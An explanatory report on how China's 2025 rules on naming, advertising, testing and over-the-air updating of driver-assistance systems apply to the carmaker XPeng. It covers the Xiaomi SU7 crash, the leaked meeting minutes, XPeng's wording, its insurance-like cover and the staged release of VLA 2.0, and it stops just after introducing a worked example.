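# XPeng under China's 2025 rules on driver-assistance marketing, testing and updates

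## The Xiaomi crash and the government's response

XPeng is an electric carmaker based in Guangzhou that markets its cars largely on their driving software. In 2025 the Chinese government limited how carmakers may name, advertise, test and update such software. Two agencies set most of these limits: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which decides which vehicle models companies may make and sell, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which oversees recalls and advertising.

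Press accounts of the restrictions usually begin with a crash that did not involve XPeng. On the night of 29 March 2025, an SU7, the first car from the smartphone maker Xiaomi, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province, killing the three university students inside. The car's driver-assistance system had been steering until a few seconds before the impact. Eighteen days later, MIIT called in the industry and told it to stop overstating what such systems can do. It is unclear whether the crash caused the restrictions, because the two agencies had already issued the underlying rules in February.

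### Who watches the road

Engineers and regulators sort driving systems into numbered levels according to who must watch the road and who must act when something goes wrong. At Level 2 (L2) the car steers and controls its speed under certain conditions, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 3 (L3) the car drives itself under defined conditions without constant supervision, but a person must take over when asked. At Level 4 (L4) the car drives itself within a defined area or set of conditions without needing a person to take over.

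The official Chinese term for an L2 system is "combined driver assistance". MIIT and SAMR's technical guide to their February rules, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南* (gov.cn), ties that term to a national standard and requires carmakers to ensure that the driver keeps performing the driving task throughout. L3 and L4 are called "conditional" and "highly" automated driving, as *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*, by the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2023), explains. The Shanghai city government's regulation on vehicle testing, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与应用管理办法* (上海市人民政府, 2021), lists three grades of automated driving under the national standards (conditional, high and full) and does not include L2. Chinese regulatory usage therefore places L2 cars outside the category of self-driving cars.

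In the spring of 2025, all the driver-assistance technology available in China was at L2 or below, according to the technology news site TechNode. That included XPeng's full system, XNGP. Its most advanced functions are navigation-guided assistance, which follows a planned route and handles lane changes and ramps along the way. XPeng calls this NGP, and Xiaomi calls its version NOA, for Navigate on Autopilot. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, a translation of an article from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, counts XPeng among the carmakers that have staked their identities on "smart driving". A fatal crash in a Xiaomi car whose NOA had recently been engaged therefore raised doubts about XPeng's main selling point as well.

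### The last seconds before the impact

Xiaomi released a summary of the car's log on 1 April. Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, lists the entries:

| Time, 29 March | Event in Xiaomi's log |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA active, speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | "Obstacle ahead" warning; the car begins to slow |
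| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers 22.06 degrees left, brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Steering 1.06 degrees right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | Impact with the concrete barrier |
| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call triggers |

The car crashed after about 17 minutes on NOA, more than seven minutes after the warning to hold the wheel. Roadworks had closed its side of the expressway, and barriers diverted traffic into the opposite lanes. Xiaomi said the car was travelling at about 97 km/h on impact.

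The SU7 was slowing from 116 km/h to 97 km/h. If it slowed evenly, it travelled roughly 59 metres in two seconds or 89 metres in three. At a constant 116 km/h it would have travelled about 64 or 97 metres, and at a constant 97 km/h about 54 or 81 metres.

Accounts disagree about the interval before impact because Xiaomi's log gives the time of impact as a range, two to four seconds after the warning. TechNode reported "no more than three seconds". *小米SU7事故后* (2025), a report in the Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报), has the car recognising the obstacle about two seconds before the collision, but also puts the takeover one second after the warning and the impact one to three seconds after that. KrASIA's article gives two seconds from warning to impact in one passage and three seconds from takeover to impact in another. The Chinese newspaper article *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025) places the car about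 64 metres from the obstacle at the warning, which is two seconds' travel at 116 km/h. KrASIA's range of 60 to 130 metres matches two to four seconds' travel at that speed. Both distance figures appear to have been calculated from Xiaomi's timestamps, not measured separately.

Even the upper end of the range left the driver little room. A car braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 65 metres to stop from 116 km/h, not counting reaction time. According to the log, this driver took over in about one second. TechNode cites a figure from the US road-safety regulator of 2.3 seconds for the average response to an imminent alert. It also cites Chinese government guidelines from September 2024 that suggest at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver's takeover, during which a car at 116 km/h travels 322 metres.

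The way the driver then braked and steered probably did not help. KrASIA's article compares the 31% brake pressure with the roughly 60% that hard braking usually takes, and an engineer told 36Kr that such a sharp turn at that speed could easily start a skid. The car did not fully clear the barrier and struck it with its front passenger side.

The SU7's automatic emergency braking, a separate function that should stop the car when a collision is imminent, apparently never engaged. 南方都市报 reported that Xiaomi later told the public the function does not respond to traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals. The car was the standard version, which lacks lidar, a laser sensor that helps detect objects at long range. An industry source told 36Kr that such camera-based systems become much less reliable beyond about 60 metres on a highway, and that they are known to have trouble with stationary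 objects at long range. If the two-second reading of the log is right, the warning came at roughly the distance that source would have expected.

All of this relies on data from Xiaomi, an interested party. Xiaomi said it had given the police its driving and system data, according to Caixin's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi’s EV Ambitions* (2025), and the SU7's owner, whose fiancée died in the crash, told reporters that he doubted the company's statement. Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* reported that the Tongling authorities had set up a special investigation team, but no official finding on the cause appears to have come out. Almost a year later, Caixin (2026) still referred only to "reports" that the doors had failed to open.

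In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s because their L2 highway assistance might not recognise or handle extreme situations adequately, according to the OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents. The defect seems similar to what happened in the Tongling crash, but the entry does not attribute the crash to it.

### The meeting of 16 April

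On 25 February 2025, a month before the crash, MIIT and SAMR issued a joint public notice on product admission, recalls and over-the-air (OTA) updates, meaning software sent remotely to cars already sold. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a law firm's summary, gives the notice's official number as 45 of 2025.

The 16 April meeting is a less clear source, and MIIT's public account of it is short. SMM's *MIIT* (2025), the English text carried by a metals-market news service, describes a session to advance work on product admission and the filing of software updates, with nearly 60 representatives from major carmakers and the ministry's own equipment centre. Officials told them to study the February 2025 Notice, test combined driver assistance fully, make the limits of their systems clear, inform users properly and "avoid exaggerated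 and false advertising". The statement does not list forbidden words or mention the crash.

A much stricter version reached the press within a day. Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025) drew on a transcript that one attendee confirmed. According to it, MIIT banned both terms from advertising for driver assistance and barred carmakers from using remote updates to test and improve such systems on customers' cars without approval. Caixin's *State Reins In ‘Autonomous’ Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025) described minutes circulating online. Two sources familiar with the matter told Caixin that the minutes were authentic.

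One person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that officials had also instructed carmakers not to hold test events with customers before a product was final, and to stop letting cars park themselves with nobody inside. Bloomberg's story, which ran in The Star as *China is reining in smart driving tech weeks after fatal crash*, names XPeng and Li Auto as companies that had invited thousands of users to such test drives. MIIT did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

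The strict version comes from between two and four people, since the attendee, Caixin's two sources and Bloomberg's one may overlap. That is decent evidence that officials said these things, but the minutes are not law, because MIIT never published them as a rule. A carmaker's binding duties are in the February 2025 Notice and existing statutes, such as the advertising law.

In practice, the difference between a rule and an official's spoken reading of it may matter less in China than elsewhere, because MIIT approves every model that a carmaker wants to sell. Companies therefore have a strong reason to treat the spoken reading as the rule, and they seem to have done so at once. Sixth Tone's *China Tells Carmakers* (2025) reported that several companies at the Shanghai motor show later that month had rushed to revise their promotional material, and that many had cut back or dropped displays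 about smart driving.

The minutes also look less like new law beside the February text, in which MIIT and SAMR had already told carmakers not to use names or marketing that imply an L2 system can serve as automated driving. Banning the word "autonomous" applies that clause to one word. Banning "smart driving" goes further, because the phrase is vaguer and half the industry was using it.

### Did the crash cause the rules?

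Some accounts explicitly attribute the stricter rules to the crash. The OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) says it "led Chinese regulators to finalize stricter safety rules". Fortune (2025) likewise attributed the tightening to the fact that the SU7 had its assistance switched on. The longer version of Reuters' story, carried by GDN Online, says only that the move "follows" the accident, which gives the order of events but not a cause.

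The February 2025 Notice came before the Xiaomi crash, so it cannot have been a response to it. A 2024 consultation draft from MIIT and SAMR, 工业和信息化部、市场监管总局's *关于进一步加强智能网联汽车准入、召回及软件在线升级管理的通知*, had almost the same clause on names and marketing. In August 2021, the trade newspaper China Electronics News printed an explanation of an earlier MIIT policy, 中国电子报's *开展准入管理 推动智能网联汽车产业创新发展* (2021). The explanation already cited accidents from failures of driving automation, and risks from remote updates, as reasons to regulate.

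At least one carmaker had begun to change its marketing before the public knew of the crash. In March, Tesla changed the Chinese name of its "Full Self-Driving" product to a phrase meaning advanced driver assistance, according to the Bloomberg story in The Star. The crash happened late on 29 March and became a national story on 1 April.

MIIT presented the April meeting as an explanation of the February 2025 Notice. The consultancy Trivium China likewise read it as a reminder to comply with rules already in force (*Will MIIT crack down on ADAS marketing?*, 2025). According to the South China Morning Post, the ministry "reiterated" even the bar on mass public testing.

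A ministry has reasons to present a reaction as a plan, though, and there are signs that officials had the crash in mind. *工信部要求汽车企业开展辅助测试,严禁夸大宣传* (纯钧, 2025), a report for the news site Huanqiu, says in addition to the text of the statement that the meeting had discussed a recent accident that caused wide public concern. Other bodies acted in the same week. On 17 April the Ministry of Public Security warned about drivers who slept, ate or used their phones with assistance on, and on 21 April the national carmakers' association told its members to keep driver assistance and autonomous driving apart, as Sixth Tone reported. Phate Zhang, founder of the data provider CnEVPost, told the South China Morning Post that regulation of navigation-guided assistance had been loose before the accident.

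Regulators softened their policy on inattentive drivers before the Tongling crash and tightened it afterwards. Under the 2024 draft, assistance would stay off for the rest of a trip if the driver's inattention triggered the car's emergency slowdown more than once. The February 2025 Notice replaced this with a general requirement for restrictions, such as blocking activation, on drivers who misuse the system. In August 2025, after the crash, SAMR and MIIT published a further draft, *关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (市场监管总局、工业和信息化部, 2025). It lists specific measures, from voice warnings and a vibrating steering wheel to reducing speed, pulling over and disabling the function, and forbids carmakers to let users switch off the monitoring. The agencies still described this draft as a way of carrying out the February 2025 Notice.

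The evidence best fits the view that the crash sped up and toughened a policy already under way. It is hard to say how much of the toughening the crash caused, because L2 driving was also spreading very fast that spring. BYD, China's largest carmaker, had put free "smart driving" features on at least 21 affordable models in February, some priced below $10,000, and rivals followed. KrASIA reported that nearly 10 million cars with highway navigation assistance were expected to ship in China during 2025, close to half of all new passenger cars. Even without the crash, officials who had worried about the marketing of these systems in 2024 would have had far more drivers to worry about by April 2025.

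## How XPeng names and advertises its driving system

XPeng launched the 2025 version of its X9 people carrier in Hong Kong on 16 April 2025, the day MIIT met the carmakers. In its English press release, the company promised "Turing AI Smart Driving" (Turing is its in-house chip) on every X9 (XPENG, 2025). It described NGP, its navigation-guided assistance, as "complete autonomous driving software" and compared the experience to being driven by a skilled human. In the standard company description at the end of the release, XPeng called its technology an "advanced driver-assistance system".

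XPeng could hardly have rewritten the release within hours of the meeting, so the wording probably reflects how the company talked before any change. It includes both phrases that officials reportedly most wanted removed.

### The discouraged words

Li (2025), in the China Daily report *STRICTER CONTROLS IMPOSED ON MARKETING OF SMART DRIVING CARS*, lists terms from the leaked minutes. Sixth Tone adds a few more from Chinese press accounts. Li gives a reason for only one term, "take over". The other reasons in the table are inferences from the definition of L2.

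| Discouraged term | How it could mislead the driver of an L2 car |
|---|---|
| "Autonomous", "self-driving" | These words fit L3 and above, where the system does the driving while it is on. An L2 driver is driving the whole time. |
| "Smart driving", "high-level smart driving" | Neither has a technical meaning, so a buyer cannot tell who must watch the road. |
| "Hands-free" | The driver may have a second or two to steer, and finding the wheel uses up some of it. |
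| "Eyes-free", "eyes-off" | At L2 the driver is supposed to notice whatever the system misses. |
| "Take over" | The term belongs to L3, where the car drives until it asks for a person. An L2 driver never handed the task over. |
| "Valet parking", "one-click summon" | Both suggest that the car can safely move with nobody inside to brake. |

The minutes recommended plain "driving-assist" (Li's translation) instead. Sixth Tone reported that officials also wanted carmakers to explain abbreviations such as NOA fully in Chinese, which would presumably apply to XPeng's NGP too.

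The objection to "take over" has a practical basis, because carmakers had been advertising how rarely drivers needed to do it. The Chinese newspaper article *智驾警钟再被敲响* (2025) quotes industry slogans such as "zero takeovers" and "only one or two takeovers a week". A driver who hears the second one may reasonably conclude that the car needs no supervision for the rest of the week. XPeng also used takeovers as a measure. In October 2024 it was aiming for less than one per 100 kilometres by the third quarter of 2025, according to cls.cn's *Behind xpeng's branding change*, which called the goal "Level 3 intelligent assisted driving". That phrase contradicts itself in Chinese regulatory usage, where assisted driving stops at Level 2.

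Carmakers had also been advertising intermediate levels, such as "L2.9" or "L2+++". Li calls "2.9" a meaningless number, which seems right, since a driver is either responsible for watching the road or not.

A public statement supports part of the leaked list. On 21 April, the carmakers' association and the China Society of Automotive Engineers jointly asked companies to use rigorous function names and avoid ambiguous expressions, according to Global Times' *Auto industry associations warn against false ads for assisted driving* (2025). The request carried no fines.

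The penalties come from older laws. GMT Eight's *Ministry of Public Security* summarises an article on them by a road-safety research centre under the Ministry of Public Security. A carmaker that advertises an L2 system as "autonomous driving" can fall under Article 28 of the Advertising Law. The market regulator can then fine it five to ten times what it spent on the advertising and, in severe cases, revoke its business licence. If the false advertising has serious consequences, such as an injury or death in a crash, Article 222 of the Criminal Law allows up to two years in prison for the people responsible.

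The date of that article is uncertain. *Road Safety* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy APCO, puts it two days before the MIIT meeting, which makes it 14 April. GMT Eight dates it to 18 April, and Sixth Tone attributes the same fines to a ministry commentary of 17 April. If APCO's date is right, the police publicised the penalties before XPeng issued the X9 release.

### What XPeng changed, and for whom

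XPeng changed its Chinese wording within two weeks. On 28 April it launched paid accident cover under the name 智能辅助驾驶安心服务, roughly "intelligent assisted driving peace-of-mind service", according to *小鹏汽车：正式推出智能辅助驾驶安心服务*, a note by 高伊楠 and 张扬 (2025) for the broker Changjiang Securities. The important addition is 辅助, "assisted". XPeng kept 智能, "intelligent" or "smart", and did not adopt the official term for L2 systems, 组合驾驶辅助 ("combined driver assistance").

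Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) of 7 May named XPeng, Xiaomi, Li Auto and Nio as companies that had switched from "smart driving" to "assisted driving". Huawei kept "advanced intelligent driving system" but added that the product was for assisted driving only. A day earlier, TAIBO's *Xiaomi, Huawei, Ideal, NIO, and Xiaopeng collectively changed their tune!* (2025) had relayed findings from reporters who visited showrooms over the May Day holiday. Sales pitches at most brands, including XPeng, had changed markedly, and staff in many showrooms now brought up smart driving only if a customer asked.

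TAIBO reports that Xiaomi changed "Xiaomi Intelligent Driving Pro" to "Xiaomi Assisted Driving Pro". Neither outlet gives the equivalent labels for XPeng, and it is unclear which labels XPeng's Chinese product pages used before and after. The closest thing to a documented change is the move from "Smart Driving" in the English X9 release to 智能辅助驾驶 in the name of the cover, but the languages and products differ, so this doesn't prove that XPeng renamed the system. XPeng kept the NGP name, in which the P stands for "Pilot".

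Showrooms also adopted the new vocabulary unevenly. Around 20 May, the China Securities Journal report *穿过“人机共驾”定责迷宫* (薛瑾, 2025) quoted a sales adviser at an XPeng store in Beijing who still called the system 智驾, the everyday short form of "smart driving".

XPeng kept the old wording longer in English. Its 28 May release for the MONA M03 Max, a cheaper saloon, still used "Smart Driving". XPeng also called its newest software an "intelligent driving system" on its British website when announcing plans for Europe in 2026. These examples suggest, but don't prove, that XPeng changed its wording in Chinese but not in English.

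That explanation only partly fits. XPeng calls the system on the European version of its G9 XPILOT ASSIST, a name the crash-test body Euro NCAP called appropriate. Euro NCAP also found that the promotional material and handbook, which it viewed in May 2025, described the system's limits correctly. In February 2026, when XPeng gave demonstration drives to delegates at a UN meeting on vehicle rules, XPENG (2026) wrote of an "AI-driven ADAS system" (ADAS is the standard English abbreviation for driver assistance). In Chinese-speaking Hong Kong, unwire.hk (2025) called XNGP a "smart driving platform" in its report on a briefing by XPeng managers on 24 April, though the phrase may be the outlet's own.

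XPeng's wording seems to depend more on its audience than on the language it is using. The company was careful where a regulator or safety body was likely to check, and looser in press releases for foreign readers, over which MIIT has little control. By August 2026 the careful wording was well established in mainland China. *小鹏发布第二代VLA630版 智能辅助驾驶体验再跃升* (观点网, 2026) relayed a company announcement about 智能辅助驾驶 ("intelligent assisted driving"), and *小鹏第二代VLA全新版本将于9月开启推送* (蔺, 2026) used just 辅助驾驶 ("assisted driving").

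### The assisted-driving cover

The cover that XPeng launched on 28 April costs 239 yuan (about $33) a year and pays up to 1 million yuan. According to SMM's *XPeng Launches Intelligent Assisted Driving Peace of Mind Service* (2025), it applies to driving and parking on every XPeng model, with no limit on the number of claims. It also stays valid for five seconds after NGP disengages, which 高伊楠 and 张扬 describe as unique in the industry.

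XPeng's five-second limit matters because a driver who sees a crash coming will usually brake or steer, which switches the assistance off. Without the limit, a carmaker could then say that its system was not driving at impact. The limit would have covered the time between takeover and impact in the Xiaomi crash.

XPeng's product is not legally insurance, though sales staff and the press call such products "smart driving insurance". 薛瑾 reported that carmakers had not registered these schemes with the insurance regulator, and XPeng's staff confirmed that XPeng itself pays the claims. A buyer must first take out compulsory and commercial car insurance with one of XPeng's five partner insurers, then add the cover in XPeng's app within 72 hours after the insurer issues the commercial policy. Someone who had helped design such schemes told 薛瑾's newspaper that the insurer generally pays the basic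 layer and the carmaker pays part of the amount above that.

XPeng is promising to pay for accidents that meet its conditions, up to a ceiling, but it is not accepting legal responsibility for the driving. In July 2025 Wang Qiang, the head of traffic management at the Ministry of Public Security, told reporters that no car on sale in China could drive itself. *Assisted driving not self-driving, police say* (Wang, 2025) reports that drivers who let go of the wheel or looked away could face compensation claims, and Yicai's *Car Drivers Bear Responsiblity During Smart-Driving Mode, Chinese Ministry Says* adds administrative penalties and criminal prosecution. XPeng's cover might help with compensation claims, but it cannot spare a driver a prison sentence.

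XPeng's insurance cover is a fairly weak sign of confidence in its driving software. Caixin's *Chinese Carmakers Roll Out Self-Driving Car Insurance as Drivers Fret Over Liability* (2025) cites Yu Qian, chief executive of the driving-software start-up QCraft, who argues that a company willing to pay for its system's failures earns more trust. He has a point, since a carmaker with poor software would lose money on such an offer. But one full payout uses up the annual fees of about 4,200 customers, which is a modest exposure if serious claims are rare, and rivals offered more. Xiaomi had announced a ceiling of 3 million yuan, and the brands allied with Huawei included their cover, worth about 4,000 yuan, free for the first year.

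The cover also works as advertising, which conflicts with what the regulators wanted. 高伊楠 and 张扬 expected it to make owners trust the system more and use it more often. The scheme designer told 薛瑾 that carmakers worry that customers won't use the feature, and that the message to them is "don't be afraid, someone will pay if you crash". More use need not mean less attention, but a driver who has just paid for protection against the system's mistakes could easily overestimate how much responsibility has shifted away from them, especially when the salesperson calls it insurance.

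### "L4" in a car the driver must watch

After dropping one exaggerated term in mainland China, XPeng began using another, "L4". Since 2025 its driving software has run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a type of AI model that links camera input to the car's actions. Pandaily's *XPeng’s Second-Gen VLA with L4 Capabilities Set for Full Rollout* (2025) reports that XPeng unveiled the second generation, VLA 2.0, as having "L4-level capabilities" and planned to launch car models in 2026 whose hardware and software would both achieve L4.

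XPeng's claims grew during 2026. At the March launch it offered an "L2++" experience as the baseline, according to GMT Eight's *Xiaopeng Motors releases its second generation VLA* (2026), reviving the kind of label that had drawn criticism a year earlier. In May it announced that tests with cars based on its GX, a model it also sells to the public, had "fully verified" that VLA 2.0 could drive at L4. 新浪汽车's *小鹏:以小鹏GX为原型车的路测车队,已经充分验证第二代VLA具备实现L4 级的自动驾驶能力* (2026) describes the test fleet as small, confined to Guangzhou and five months into testing. In August XPeng said that one technical base now spanned L2 to L4 and could be used in both consumer cars and robotaxis (taxis without a human driver), according to 孙's *小鹏汽车第二代VLA大模型已实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026).

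XPeng has a reasonable defence, because it runs related software in two kinds of vehicle, one of which is meant to operate without a driver. 凤凰网科技's *小鹏汽车宣布进入主驾无人关键道路验证阶段，第二代VLA实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026) reports the company's claim that a model "can reach up to L4", which describes what engineers hope to build on it. Investors have a legitimate interest in that ambition. The Chinese announcements of the same week also called the version for private cars assisted driving, so an attentive reader could distinguish it from the driverless version.

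An L4 car must be designed and tested on the basis that no human will need to take over, and somebody must answer for it on that basis. The level doesn't measure driving skill, so XPeng's consumer cars are L2 however good the model inside them is. In this respect, "L4-capable" is the same kind of claim as "L2.9", only bolder. A buyer who learns in the same week that VLA 2.0 has reached L4 and that it will arrive in their car in September has good reason to conclude that the car will then be L4.

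XPeng also benefits from the ambiguity. The police research centre observed that carmakers choose to classify their systems as L2 partly to keep the human driver legally responsible. A company that does this while advertising L4 capability attracts buyers with the higher level but takes on the liability of the lower one. Such advertising is hard to reconcile with the February 2025 Notice's clause on names and marketing. *China proposes tighter rules on marketing of assisted driving features* (Li, 2025) reports that the August 2025 draft would also stop companies from claiming capabilities their vehicles lack. XPeng's "L4" label fairly describes a goal when applied to robotaxi tests, but using it for cars sold to consumers revives much of the confusion that the rules were meant to end.

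### He Xiaopeng and the UN rule

The same blurring appeared in remarks by XPeng's chairman and chief executive, He Xiaopeng, on 26 June 2026. The UN's vehicle-rules forum had just approved a new series of amendments to UN Regulation 171, which sets technical requirements for "driver control assistance systems". *He Xiaopeng* (2026), an article on the Chinese car-news site Gasgoo, reports his view that the amendments would in effect let "autonomous driving" enter the EU and other markets legally from late 2026. Gasgoo was translating a social-media post, so the English may be less careful than the original.

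Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, as its title shows. The same UN session adopted a separate regulation for automated driving systems, which UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* lists alongside the amendments. XPeng knows the distinction, since by its own account it had taken part in the talks on the assistance rule since 2023 and joined those on automated driving in 2025.

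In He Xiaopeng's favour, the amendments bring driver assistance and automated driving closer together. They let drivers take their hands off the wheel in more situations and let the car start more manoeuvres by itself. UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that Norway's representative objected to the draft, fearing that it might bring assistance "too close" to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them again.

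The less assistance differs from automation, the more the choice of word matters, because drivers are less able to tell from the car's behaviour which one they are using. By October, reports described XPeng's plan for Europe in more modest terms. TechNode's *XPENG targets 2027 European launch for advanced driver-assistance system* (2026) called NGP a driver-assistance system that was due in 2027 and that XPeng was still working on with local regulators.

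## How XPeng tests and releases new driving software

XPeng must follow the February 2025 notice from MIIT and SAMR when it changes how its driving system works in cars that customers already own. The notice allows over-the-air (OTA) updates, although the 2025 restrictions are often misread as a ban on them. For the simplest kind of update, a carmaker only has to file the details with the two agencies before releasing it.

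### Four routes for an update

When a carmaker applies for product admission, MIIT's approval of a vehicle model, it fills in a table of the model's main technical parameters. MIIT approves these parameters, and the cars that leave the factory should match them. The notice added entries on driver assistance, including how the car senses its surroundings, which driving and parking functions it has, how it interacts with the driver and how it receives updates. CMS explains that carmakers had to supply the new entries for models MIIT had approved before 1 June 2025.

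What an update does to this table largely decides how much permission it needs.

| What the update does | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the main technical parameters as they are | File the update, then send it |
| Changes a main technical parameter | Get a product-change permit and file the update before sending it |
| Involves an automated-driving function (L3 or above) | Get a separate permit under the product-admission rules |
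| Removes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall procedure and immediately stop making and selling the defective cars. If the fix changes a main technical parameter, production can resume only after a product-change permit |

Filing an update demands less of a carmaker than getting approval for it. According to the agencies' official explanation, which China Electronics News printed in March 2025, the carmaker submits the update's purpose, an assessment of its effects and a list of the systems and functions it changes, and may then go ahead with the update. The carmaker also does the testing. If no national standard covers an item in a product-admission application, the company may submit a report based on its own specifications. For a function as new as city NGP, that probably left XPeng considerable room to decide what counted as a pass.

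Before each update, the carmaker must tell owners what it is for, what will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable during it, and must get their confirmation. Afterwards, it must tell them the result. This protects owners from unannounced changes in how their cars behave, but they cannot judge whether the company tested the new version properly.

The notice also requires carmakers to report crashes that happen while L2 assistance is in use. They must report to both agencies within 48 hours of the crash, or within 24 hours if it injures or kills someone or has a significant social impact. A report on the Tongling crash would have been due by about 22:44 on 30 March 2025, before Xiaomi published its summary of the log. The rule is vague about how long after a takeover a crash still counts, and CMS's summary gives no cut-off. This mattered in the Tongling crash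 because the driver had taken over a second or more before impact.

Companies report less serious events in periodic filings, due in the first 15 working days of April, July and October for the previous quarter, and of January for the previous year. The filings cover the number of cars with L2 assistance, the hours and distance driven on it, and the times it shut itself off because it had failed or reached its limits. CMS found it unclear whether a company with no events to report must still file. Officials should learn more from these filings than from the takeover rates in carmakers' marketing, which depend partly on how cautious drivers are.

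The notice sets no penalties, so the agencies have to use older rules. CMS lists fines of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan for a company that still fails to file required information or recall plans after being ordered to, and 500,000 to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for one that keeps refusing to cooperate with a defect investigation. These fines are probably less of a threat to a carmaker than losing its licence, which is possible in severe cases, or having trouble with its next product admission.

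### Testing on customers

The leaked minutes of the 16 April meeting went further than the notice. According to *China puts brakes on chaos in smart driving sector*, a CnEVPost report reprinted by Xalq Qazeti, carmakers were to stop testing driver assistance on the public, send out fewer updates and only after sufficient verification, and handle emergency updates as recalls or production halts. MIIT's own statement, which SMM carried, did not include these instructions.

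Accounts of the testing limit differ. CnEVPost describes a halt, while Ren, in *China to crack down on EV self-driving technology, ‘autonomous driving’ claims*, cites a transcript in which MIIT barred mass testing unless the relevant authorities had approved it. Reuters also describes an exception for approved tests. The conditional version seems more likely, because the February 2025 Notice provides an official channel for testing cars already on sale. Under this "sandbox supervision", a carmaker gives SAMR a test plan that includes measures to protect consumers, and technical bodies under SAMR guide the work. The tests generally last no more than 24 months and are meant to find hazards the company missed, or problems that arise when traffic rules or road conditions change.

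According to Bloomberg's source, the limit is meant to keep unfinished software away from ordinary drivers, not to stop every test on public roads. Phate Zhang of CnEVPost made a similar case to Ren, arguing that widespread tests were risky because most drivers did not know the basics of autonomous driving. That objection applies much less to tests with trained drivers.

Published accounts of the minutes give no number for update frequency, and the notice sets no limit, so a carmaker could file an update every week and still comply. There is a reasonable case for slowing down, since each new version can behave differently in situations that a driver thought they understood. But if the old version makes more mistakes, holding back a better one exposes drivers to those mistakes for longer.

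Treating emergency fixes as recalls addresses part of that problem by giving urgent repairs a separate process. But a recall is public and stops sales, whereas an "improvement" needs only a filing, so a company that finds a dangerous fault has an incentive to describe the fix as an ordinary upgrade. SAMR reviews filings partly to catch this.

### XPeng's releases before and after April 2025

Wang Haiyan, a manager at XPeng, told reporters in April 2025 that the company's cockpit system, which runs the screens and voice assistant, had received 22 major and 128 minor updates during 2024, according to unwire.hk. That averages 12.5 updates a month, or 1.8 counting only the major ones, though Wang gave the average as 1.5. Because these figures cover the cockpit system, they are at best a rough guide to how often XPeng changed its driving software. XPeng had also run the large test drives for users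 that Bloomberg described.

XPeng's first VLA system reached users in September 2025, according to an AI-generated timeline that accompanies Caixin's *XPeng Wins Permit for Robotaxi Tests* (2026). XPeng announced the system's successor two months later and released it to customers in stages.

| Date | Step in the release of VLA 2.0 |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | XPeng unveils the model and promises to invite "pioneer users" by the end of December |
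| 1 December 2025 | XPeng tells investors that users in China will join a "pilot program" later that month |
| 2 March 2026 | XPeng opens test drives to more than 200 media outlets |
| 11 March 2026 | Planned start of customer test drives at 732 stores |
| 19 March 2026 | Planned start of the update for owners of the P7, G7 and X9 in the Ultra trims |
| April 2026 | Planned extension to the P7+, G9, G6 and range-extended G7 |

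In its event announcement, XPENG (2025) promised that pioneer users would "co-create and experience" the software. XPENG's *VEHICLE DELIVERY RESULTS FOR NOVEMBER 2025* (2025), a stock-exchange filing, mentions the pilot programme. According to Pandaily, an XPeng vice president wrote on 16 December that some people would officially get to experience the new version before the full rollout. All three statements are about the future, and it is unclear whether the programme took place.

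The store drives are better documented, though the evidence again comes from an advance announcement. Monika's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March* gives the dates for the media and customer drives, and Internet Info Agency (2026) gives the schedule for owners. If XPeng kept to these dates, customers drove cars with VLA 2.0 eight days before the first owners received it.

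The test drives in shop cars probably did not breach the limit on public testing, if the cars ran a version that XPeng had finished testing and was about to release. A customer who tries finished software is taking an ordinary test drive, even a week before launch. The December programme is harder to defend on the available facts. People who "co-create" software are presumably helping to finish it, and XPeng was still changing VLA 2.0 rapidly. According to Caixin's AI-generated summary, the software went through 468 versions between November and early March, about four a day if the count began at the November launch. Most of these must have been internal, but the pace suggests that the December software was some way from final.

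XPeng may have had approval for the programme, or limited it to rides with an employee in charge. It may also have sent the software to volunteers' own cars. In that case it should have filed the update first, because under the agencies' explanation the four routes apply to every update, with no exception for those sent to a small group.

Much less is known about testing by XPeng's own staff. Monika relays company results from Guangzhou's evening rush hour, where the system reportedly got through traffic almost as fast as experienced drivers. Gasgoo's *2026, Will Compliance Become the Entry Ticket for the Intelligent Driving Race?* mentions third-party field tests. Neither account gives the number of test drivers or the distance they covered, so it is unclear whether professional testing replaced some of the work that customers used to do.

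XPeng still gives some owners early access in Europe, where MIIT's limit doesn't apply. In March 2026 it announced an "Early Access Program" for a European update that refined functions such as adaptive cruise control, before the public release later that month. In November it opened public testing of its urban driver assistance there, partly to collect data on local roads and driving habits, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026). XPeng evidently still finds such programmes useful, which fits the idea that Chinese rules made it more cautious at home, but the pilot it plans in China in December suggests otherwise.

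The rules also did not visibly delay VLA 2.0. XPeng had promised a full rollout in the first quarter of 2026 and began it in March, although several models had to wait until April. It is uncertain whether XPeng now updates its cars less often, because no count of updates for 2025 or 2026 is comparable to the one for 2024.

### Which route VLA 2.0 would take

XPeng's filings for VLA 2.0 do not appear to be public, so the following example shows how the four routes work, not what the company did.

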